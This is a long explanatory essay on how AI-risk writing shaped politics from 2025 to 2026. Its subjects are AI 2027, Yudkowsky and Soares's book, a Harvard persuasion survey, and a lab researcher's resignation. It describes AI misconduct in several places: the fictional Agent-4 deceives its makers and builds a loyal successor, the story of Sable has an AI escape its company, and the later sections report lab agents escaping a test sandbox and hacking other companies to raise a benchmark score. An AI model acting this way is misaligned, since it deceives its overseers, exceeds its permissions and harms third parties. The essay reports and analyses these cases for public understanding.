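In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission", which the order compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists at national laboratories AI tools and data for their research. Aschenbrenner had expected a project that would bring the leading AI companies together to build AGI, which the mission does not do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judges that Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates have been more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

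### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) for a wider audience than Aschenbrenner had written for. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, which had published the essay on AI risk that OpenAI's founders discussed in 2016. Kokotajlo had a record as a forecaster. He and his colleagues say that a scenario he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT got many things wrong but correctly predicted controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

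AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Early in 2027, China steals its best model, Agent-2. Later models write nearly all of OpenBrain's code and make its research many times faster, and by September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them. The news leaks, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only months behind.

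In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and, around 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4 and returns to an older model whose reasoning people can read. The government helps OpenBrain stay ahead by giving it other American companies' computing power. OpenBrain's new models are safe, and the United States reaches a deal with China, but a very small group of people now controls superintelligence. A podcast introduction, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarises the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and puts the scenario's readership in the millions.

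Both endings depend on three assumptions:

- Automating AI research makes AI much more capable within months, although companies still need chips and time for experiments.
- Training can give a model goals that its makers did not choose, and a capable model will hide them. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with dates.
- Neither the United States nor China wants to stop while the other is close behind.

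The assumption about hidden goals matters most, because without it the race ending has no villain.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, calls the scenario an impressive forecast and praises its emphasis on AI that improves AI. But MIRI considers the race ending the only realistic one, because the happier slowdown ending requires "wildly optimistic miracles".

### What Vance said in Rome

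Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, had Kokotajlo on his podcast on 15 May 2025, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. His next guest was Vance, whom he interviewed at the American embassy in Rome. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told him, adding that he had not listened to the podcast. Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. The same words appear in Metacast's machine-made transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, and in the long extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in *AI #117*.

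Vance had not adopted the scenario's view of how fast AI would change the world. Douthat asked whether an economic revolution was likely while the administration was in office. Vance answered that cash machines had not abolished bank tellers, and agreed that he was predicting relatively slow change. He expected AI to let truck drivers sleep and earn more. His main worry was social. He said that young people were already dating less, and that teenagers might come to choose chatbots that gave them a "dopamine rush" over other people. He also feared AI attacks on communications in space and a loss of cybersecurity that would leave nobody's bank account safe. He brought up the paper immediately after describing these last two fears.

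Douthat then asked whether the government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Douthat's question had introduced both the pause and the "arms race component," so the answer is good evidence of how Vance weighed a pause against the risk from China, but weak evidence that *AI 2027* had led him to consider either.

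Vance then said that the Catholic Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI. Leo XIV had chosen his name partly with AI in mind, after the pope who responded to the industrial age, and Vance had talked to the Pope about technology that same day. A year later, in May 2026, Leo issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Brookings (2026) describes as a 42,000-word treatise on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Vance said that what he had read of it "sounds very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026).

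Vance's worry about chatbots seems to have lasted longer than any interest in Agent-4. When a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times, he spoke of a "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connects this remark with his unease about people treating AI as a person.

### The House hearing of June 2025

Five weeks after the interview, on 25 June, the House select committee on China held its hearing on AI. The committee had called it to discuss how the United States could stay ahead of China, but several members asked about losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, who had opened with the clip from *The Matrix*, said that nobody should release American or Chinese AGI until it was known to be safe, and he was working on a bill to require this. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked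 whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system that would then act independently.

Tokuda's question describes the plot of *AI 2027*, but she could have got the idea from many other places, including the hearing's witnesses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members that he expected extremely powerful systems within about eighteen months. The hearing is weaker evidence of the scenario's influence than of how members combined two fears, since they could worry that AI would escape human control and still want America to build it first.

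### Did the scenario encourage a race with China?

Some critics of *AI 2027* say that politicians took it as a reason to race China, whatever its authors intended. There is some support for this in the text. China steals the American model, and the better ending depends partly on the United States having enough of a lead to slow down, which is also Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. A hurried reader could conclude that the United States should build a lead now and worry about safety later. Vance's answer about China is consistent with this reading.

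Others were encouraged that a vice-president would discuss a pause at all. Mowshowitz took Vance to mean that he would accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined in. He called this "an opening bid", and it was much better than he had expected. Vance's tone had changed since his Paris speech on AI opportunity in February. AI 2027 may have contributed, but Vance was also speaking to a Catholic columnist on the day he had discussed technology with the Pope.

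The Trump administration was treating AI as a race with China well before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in January that no American should accept a world in which China could outcompete the United States in AI, and a month later that needless regulation would help China win. *Beyond human control*, an article posted by alibazdar (2025), quotes both remarks and says that officials saw falling behind China as a bigger danger than rogue AI. *AI 2027* cannot have started this policy, although it may have given the policy's supporters another argument.

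The administration's next actions fit neither account well. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title, that promised less regulation and faster construction of data centres. The plan also called for research on controlling AI and for tests of advanced models for national-security risks, but it had no provision for a pause. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China. A government that expected either a race to superintelligence or a loss of control over AI would have had little reason to let China buy those chips.

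In the week of Vance's interview, the administration also agreed to very large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner wanted the biggest data centres built in the United States. Commercial motives explain these sales better than either *AI 2027* or Aschenbrenner's essays do. Dubach counts commercial deals and looser export controls among the main departures from Aschenbrenner's forecast. On this evidence, *AI 2027* reached the vice president but had no visible effect on what the administration did that year.

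### Later dates and a plan

*AI 2027* depicts superintelligence arriving in 2027, a date its authors never all expected. According to Lifland, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, meaning the date by which he gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later. They kept the original dates, and many readers took the title as a firm prediction.

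Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Most of its descriptions of events had held up, but progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 30 months between publication and the committee's decision about Agent-4 would become about 46, moving the decision from October 2027 to early 2029. This estimate assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI researchers keep speeding up progress. At the end of 2025 the group had already published a new forecasting model that put several of the scenario's milestones in the early 2030s.

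The delay weakens AI 2027's forecast more than its warning. The argument about Agent-4 does not depend on the year, and a few more years would give governments time to act. But putting a date in the title makes it easier for readers to dismiss the whole scenario when that date passes, and the group's next scenario also has a date in its title, 2040.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026. They call its "Plan A" a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. They agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both sides comply, then spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power more widely. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have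 paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A addresses two weaknesses of *AI 2027*. The earlier scenario gave readers no good outcome to aim for, since even its slowdown ending left a few people in charge of everything. That ending also depended on an American lead, which gave readers a reason to race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under Plan A, "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop AI slowly. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the most dangerous stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

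Verification is meant to solve the problem that Vance raised in Rome, that China might not stop when the United States does. It is also the part of the plan most open to Aschenbrenner's objection. If a country can hide enough chips to start its own intelligence explosion, or finish one before inspectors notice, a treaty may leave the side that keeps to it worse off than no treaty would. If inspectors can find large data centres and the banned research needs them, cheating takes longer and the other side has time to respond. The disagreement is therefore partly technical, and better algorithms could make it harder to settle by reducing the computing power needed to cheat.

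Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it with Lawfare. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that policymakers would find it persuasive at all. The commenter wrote that politicians neither know nor care what an "acausal trade" is (roughly, cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other), and that much of the piece was too "out there" for them. Vance did read the group's previous scenario, which was also strange, but when he talked about AI afterwards he focused on dating, bank accounts and China.

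## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argued that anyone could foresee the result of building superintelligence, even though nobody could know when it would arrive. Unlike the scenario writers, Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date, and they called on governments to halt the work everywhere. In a 2025 newsletter item of the same title, MIRI described the book as its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI".

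The book came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the bestseller lists. Within a year Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence, but he had spoken about losing control of AI before the book was published, as had most of the politicians known to have praised it. The clearest evidence that its argument changed anyone's mind comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, after which about a third of the people surveyed raised their estimate of the danger.

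### The argument and the treaty

Yudkowsky had been making the argument for about twenty years. The book applies it to neural networks in four steps:

1. Engineers grow these systems and do not design them in detail. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from the numbers why it behaves as it does. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, its makers cannot find the faulty line and delete it.
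2. Systems that pursue goals persistently do better at many tasks, so training that rewards success also favours the pursuit of goals.
3. The goals that result need not be the ones the trainers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sugar, and later invented sweeteners with no food value.
4. A machine far more capable than people, with goals of this kind, would take the resources that people need to live. The authors do not claim to know how. A chess player cannot predict which moves the program Stockfish will make, but can predict that Stockfish will win.

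Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This leaves open the possibility that people might one day build it safely by some other method. Unlike Bostrom, they do not hedge, and they tell readers that they are not exaggerating for effect.

The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and eventually destroys humanity. The book presents the story as one possible route to extinction, not a forecast, so a missed date can't discredit it as one may discredit *AI 2027*.

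In the last part, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to monitor powerful AI chips, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in a country that refused to comply, as Yudkowsky had already written in *TIME*. Specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, might be exempt. MIRI published an annotated draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out, and later a longer draft agreement. These drafts gave officials far more to work with than Bostrom's book had.

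### The title, the endorsements and the bestseller lists

Some allies of Yudkowsky and Soares thought they should talk about job losses or terrorists using chatbots instead of extinction. Soares rejects this advice in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He argues that people notice when a speaker is hiding his real concern, and that officials he had met since 2023 responded better to blunt warnings than he had been told to expect. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there might not be time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

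Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the quarrel between moderates and MIRI over tone in *Book Review*. Moderates believed that a cautious tone kept universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI believed that the public was tired of careful messaging and might respond to a case stated without hedging. Alexander noted that each side sincerely held its view of AI and also happened to think that its own tone was better publicity. The book's launch could not settle which tone works better, because that would require giving similar groups of readers blunt and moderate versions of the same argument.

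MIRI collected endorsements for months before publication, many from people with no connection to AI safety. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the book "clearly written and compelling". Fiona Hill, formerly of the White House National Security Council, called it serious in every respect. A reader commenting on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in effect described good blurbs as elite cues, unusually useful for a book with such a title because a stranger could not otherwise tell how seriously to take it.

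Some of the book's endorsers did not accept its thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He praised the book's proposals for guardrails. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on nuclear weapons, by contrast, found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling.

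The preorder campaign began in May. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares announced a short book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. People who preordered could attend an online conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, the blogger who had spread Bostrom's ideas in 2015. Supporters entered a competition to design advertisements. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explained that American orders counted most towards the bestseller lists, that the lists' compilers could penalise orders of more than about 50 copies, and that orders of around ten were fine.

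The effort worked, and the book placed seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction on the *New York Times* lists dated 5 October 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* celebrated both placings on LessWrong. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that without their help the book might never have made the list. Early orders all count in the first week, so the placings partly measure how well an existing community organised its purchases.

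MIRI's fundraising appeal of December 2025 and its newsletter of March 2026 both give the book's rank but not the number of copies sold. Before publication, a supporter put preorders at about 5,000, citing a question session about the book, but that figure is second-hand and excludes later sales. Without a sales total, nobody can yet make a sound comparison with the 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence* that Oxford reported. By March 2026 the book had Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions, with Dutch, Portuguese and Japanese ones due within weeks.

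Yudkowsky and Soares also gave many interviews, including to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the video maker Hank Green, and MIRI (2025) estimated that their appearances drew millions of views. Far more people probably encountered the argument this way than by reading the book. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work, and wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned. It then expanded its communications staff from five to thirteen by March, when it asked supporters to fill cinemas on the opening weekend of *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears.

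### What the reviewers said

Reviewers mostly found the book easy to read but disagreed about whether it was right. David Shariatmadari, the *Guardian*'s nonfiction books editor, found it clear and its conclusions hard to accept, and urged anyone who cared about the future to read it. Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and hoped they were false. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called it "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed", and thought the effort would be better directed at problems such as climate change.

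The most common complaint was a lack of evidence. Chilson (2026), in the *Reason* article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wrote from a libertarian magazine that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments. Adam Becker made a similar objection in *The Atlantic*, although he considered Yudkowsky and Soares earnest and not motivated by money. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, agreed that the situation was worrying but thought it much less worrying than they claimed.

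In a retrospective on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents inside OpenAI had got onto the internet and broken into other companies' systems over the previous year. These incidents, which reviewers in autumn 2025 could not have weighed, support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence that everyone will die, because people could still shut those agents down. The book's argument is about machines that people could not shut down, which no one can observe before they exist.

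Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine close to the authors' movement, and engaged with the argument in more detail. Collier wrote that the first two thirds of the book repeat a story that the authors' circle had worked out on blogs and mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008. At the time, Yudkowsky expected people to write an AI's reasoning by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would amount to much, which he has since admitted was a mistake. Collier objected that the technology had turned out to be completely different, yet the authors' conclusion had not changed.

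Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but stressed that he was not speaking for Yudkowsky, replied in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the argument had never depended on the kind of machine. He said any system able to end wars or cure ageing would be very hard to make safe, because far more possible goals are indifferent to people than friendly to them. He thought neural networks made the problem worse because their makers understand them less well than they would understand a hand-written program.

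This answers the charge of inconsistency, but another commenter pointed out that "hard to make safe" is a weaker claim than "will kill everyone". A machine might be able to win any contest with humanity and still strike a bargain, or it might have no goals of its own and remain a tool. Sabien answered that such alternatives tend to fail under close inspection. Whether they do depends on how neural networks acquire goals in training, so the type of machine does matter when arguing from "dangerous" to "everyone dies".

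Collier also raised the familiar objection that an AI trained on human writing may pick up human values. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected this, and they answer in the book that a system can learn to predict the words of kind people without becoming kind, as an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a pub without getting drunk. The analogy shows that a system can imitate people without sharing their motives, but not that this is the usual result. A model that has practised human reasoning billions of times may pick up more than an actor does in an evening.

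Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the book's proposed remedies were even less likely than the catastrophe. His instinct was that its scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he could not be sure they were wrong. If many readers finished the book equally unsure, it would have made them more worried without persuading them.

### The Harvard survey

Soares presented the book at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, including the one about human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could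 match 89 who answered both.

For the main question, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that the companies developing it went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent before the talk and between 60 and 80 percent afterwards. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

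The 20-point rise in the median, measured between the midpoints of the ranges, makes the effect look larger than it was. The median depends only on the range that the middle person chose, so a few people crossing a boundary can move it. Most of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and those who changed had usually heard little about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Same estimate | Lowered their estimate | Mean change (points) |
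|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Sixty percent of the people who knew a little moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they warn that two people are too few to establish a trend. The experts may also have heard everything before and had no reason to change their minds.

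The audience's average confidence in its estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk had little room to grow and rose only from 93 to 96 percent, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The respondents were unusual in having chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies, which may account for some of the difference. The sample also excludes everyone who answered only one survey. Forty people completed the first but not the second, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the talk's effect.

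Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not see whether people also change their answers after an hour of ordinary discussion about AI, or just because they are asked the same question again. Their statistical tests make it very unlikely that the rise was random noise, but the tests cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the speaker, the mood of the room or a wish to give the answer the event seemed to call for. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but social pressure could also raise both numbers.

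Attendees took the second survey right after the talk, so it did not measure what they thought a month later. It was also the only survey with a question about how much they had already known. People surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and his co-author on the study had moderated the event. They disclosed the weaknesses of the design, but an evaluation by independent researchers would be more convincing.

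The study is still better evidence of persuasion than a bestseller ranking, because it records what the same people thought before and after. It suggests that an hour with one of the book's authors can change the minds of newcomers who are willing to listen. It doesn't show whether reading the book at home has the same effect.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book's publication, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. More than 800 people had signed it by that day. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Meghan, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and two figures on the American right, Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.

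The book may have influenced the statement. The timing fits, and the statement's demand is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Bengio and Bannon endorsed the book and signed the statement, and Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, called the book the most important of the decade in a blurb for its British edition.

Separate organising explains the statement better than the book does. The institute had been gathering signatures on letters about AI since 2015 and could have written another without the book. Five weeks is also a short time in which to recruit signatories as varied as an admiral, a duke and a former national security adviser. On 22 September, six days after the book's publication, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations a separate call for international limits on dangerous uses of AI, with about 200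 prominent signatories. Three non-profits had organised it, and they must have begun well before the book came out.

People could also sign the statement for reasons that have little to do with the book. Its short preamble mentions the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity before it mentions extinction. Someone who expects AI to destroy livelihoods but finds the extinction story absurd could sign in good conscience. The book may have helped a little by making a ban a familiar idea to people deciding whether to sign. Dated invitations would show how many had agreed before the book was published on 16 September.

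The institute kept building the same kind of coalition. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) describes an event the institute organised in Washington that September. The programme listed Sanders, Bannon, and the senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who had brought up songwriters and jobs at Altman's hearing in 2023. Both senators had moved much closer to the subject of superintelligence in those three years, but nothing on record connects either of them with the book.

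### Sanders and other politicians

In its fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that various members of Congress, whom it did not name, had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. They may well have said so, but possibly out of politeness, and without names nobody can check what they thought before.

Most of the politicians who can be identified were already worried about AI before the book came out. Sherman, who held up the book in January 2026, had been warning of superintelligence since 2000. Bannon's programme *War Room* had for several years employed an editor to attack AI and transhumanism. Soares recalls a dinner before the book's publication at which people were discussing terrorists who might use AI. An elected official told them he was more urgently worried that somebody might, within three years, build an AI that improved itself and wiped out humanity.

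Sanders is the most prominent case. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers to brief him on superintelligence by March 2026. He released a video of the meeting, and a two-minute excerpt spread widely on Twitter. But the book did not start his concern, because in July 2025, two months before it was published, he had already told Gizmodo that very knowledgeable people feared humans would not be able to control AI. He could have picked up that concern from any of the researchers who were talking to senators by then, possibly including Yudkowsky and Soares.

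Yudkowsky and Soares may have had more effect on what Sanders asked for. In 2025 he had spoken about AI mainly as a threat to workers. At the assembly in September 2026 he demanded a complete ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China, and he soon introduced a bill for the ban. These demands are close to the book's proposals, but also to those of the Future of Life Institute, and the assembly was the institute's event.

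In late November 2025 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. The book had become a bestseller, which may have helped him get the invitation. But he had addressed American senators two years earlier, before the book came out, so he might have been invited anyway.

The book seems to have mattered little to most of Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports on the alarm that followed a departing Anthropic researcher's warning in September 2026, about a year after the book's publication. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". He overlooked three years of briefings and hearings, but he could hardly have said this if the book had been widely read on Capitol Hill. MIRI gave a similar account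 that autumn, linking the new global conversation about AI to the researcher's resignation, calls for a slowdown from company heads and employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

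## Warnings from inside the laboratories, September 2026

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, alarmed Congress. On 8 September 2026 he posted a short thread on X saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A senior researcher still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him that night. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, a faster response than earlier warnings from the laboratories had drawn.

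Most of those members' proposals predated Coxon's posts, and Congress had enacted none of them by early December. His thread also followed half a year of growing public anger over data centres and a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' computers. These events could explain much of the reaction, and their timing helps to separate their effects from those of his thread.

### The July letter

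On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the internet. The agents then hacked at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Anthropic announced similar break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI did, and PBS reported that both companies paused some tests.

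On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories. Fortune (2026) also names the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. A copy of the list from 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 267 anonymous signatories.

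The letter relied on the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not use the term. It said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who printed the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

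The letter was also cautious. It did not mention extinction, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not call for a stop or a pause. A chief executive could therefore sign it and continue training models.

### Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought it was more careful than OpenAI. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

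Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* prints the thread, in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that people building them "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out. Executives softened this in public, he added, but he had heard them express fear in private.

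He then explained why such people kept building AI. Many at OpenAI, he said, had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a gamble that no private company should take. He thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories easier to reach, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

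The thread leaves out much of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, including why a superintelligent machine would have bad goals or resist shutdown. Coxon's evidence was what his colleagues believed, so the thread could persuade readers mainly as an elite cue. This made it quick to read but hard to check. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure they were under.

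Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, provided some of the missing confirmation. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

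Hubinger soon added that he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improved themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that current models posed no risk of extinction. But IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* misreported Hubinger's estimate as under 10 percent, the reverse of what he had written.

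Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior people tended to worry more. Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They were well placed to describe opinion inside Anthropic, but their accounts are much weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general, since Coxon said that OpenAI was different.

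### From the posts to Amodei's essay

By Wednesday 9 September the thread had over 115 million views, and lawmakers from both parties were responding to it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, said on a television talk show that he had read all of it and found it "highly concerning". It reminded him of an interview the year before in which Elon Musk had given a similar estimate, putting the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to IBTimes' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first".

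Politicians responded quickly. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China about testing and guardrails. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley told him that a Senate subcommittee was investigating it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

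On the same day, California enacted the first state law to set rules for independent auditors of AI products. The timing was a coincidence, because a legislature needs more than a day to write and pass such a bill.

On Thursday NBC published interviews with Benton and with Josh Engels, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Both had left to join METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could become dangerous. "There are no adults in the room," Engels said. The Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was open to slowing down.

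*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, were calling for action. Party leaders were much less excited. The House had only four working days left before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

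Coxon's posts may have hurried Amodei, but they did not give him the idea. Amodei's title repeats the phrase from the July letter, which he had signed, and Altman had already talked about pacing that month. The commitment to outside evaluators, however, was new.

Most of the plans in Congress were also older than the thread:

| Proposal | Main supporters | Was it older than Coxon's posts? | What became of it |
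|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Yes, they announced it on 3 September | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it |
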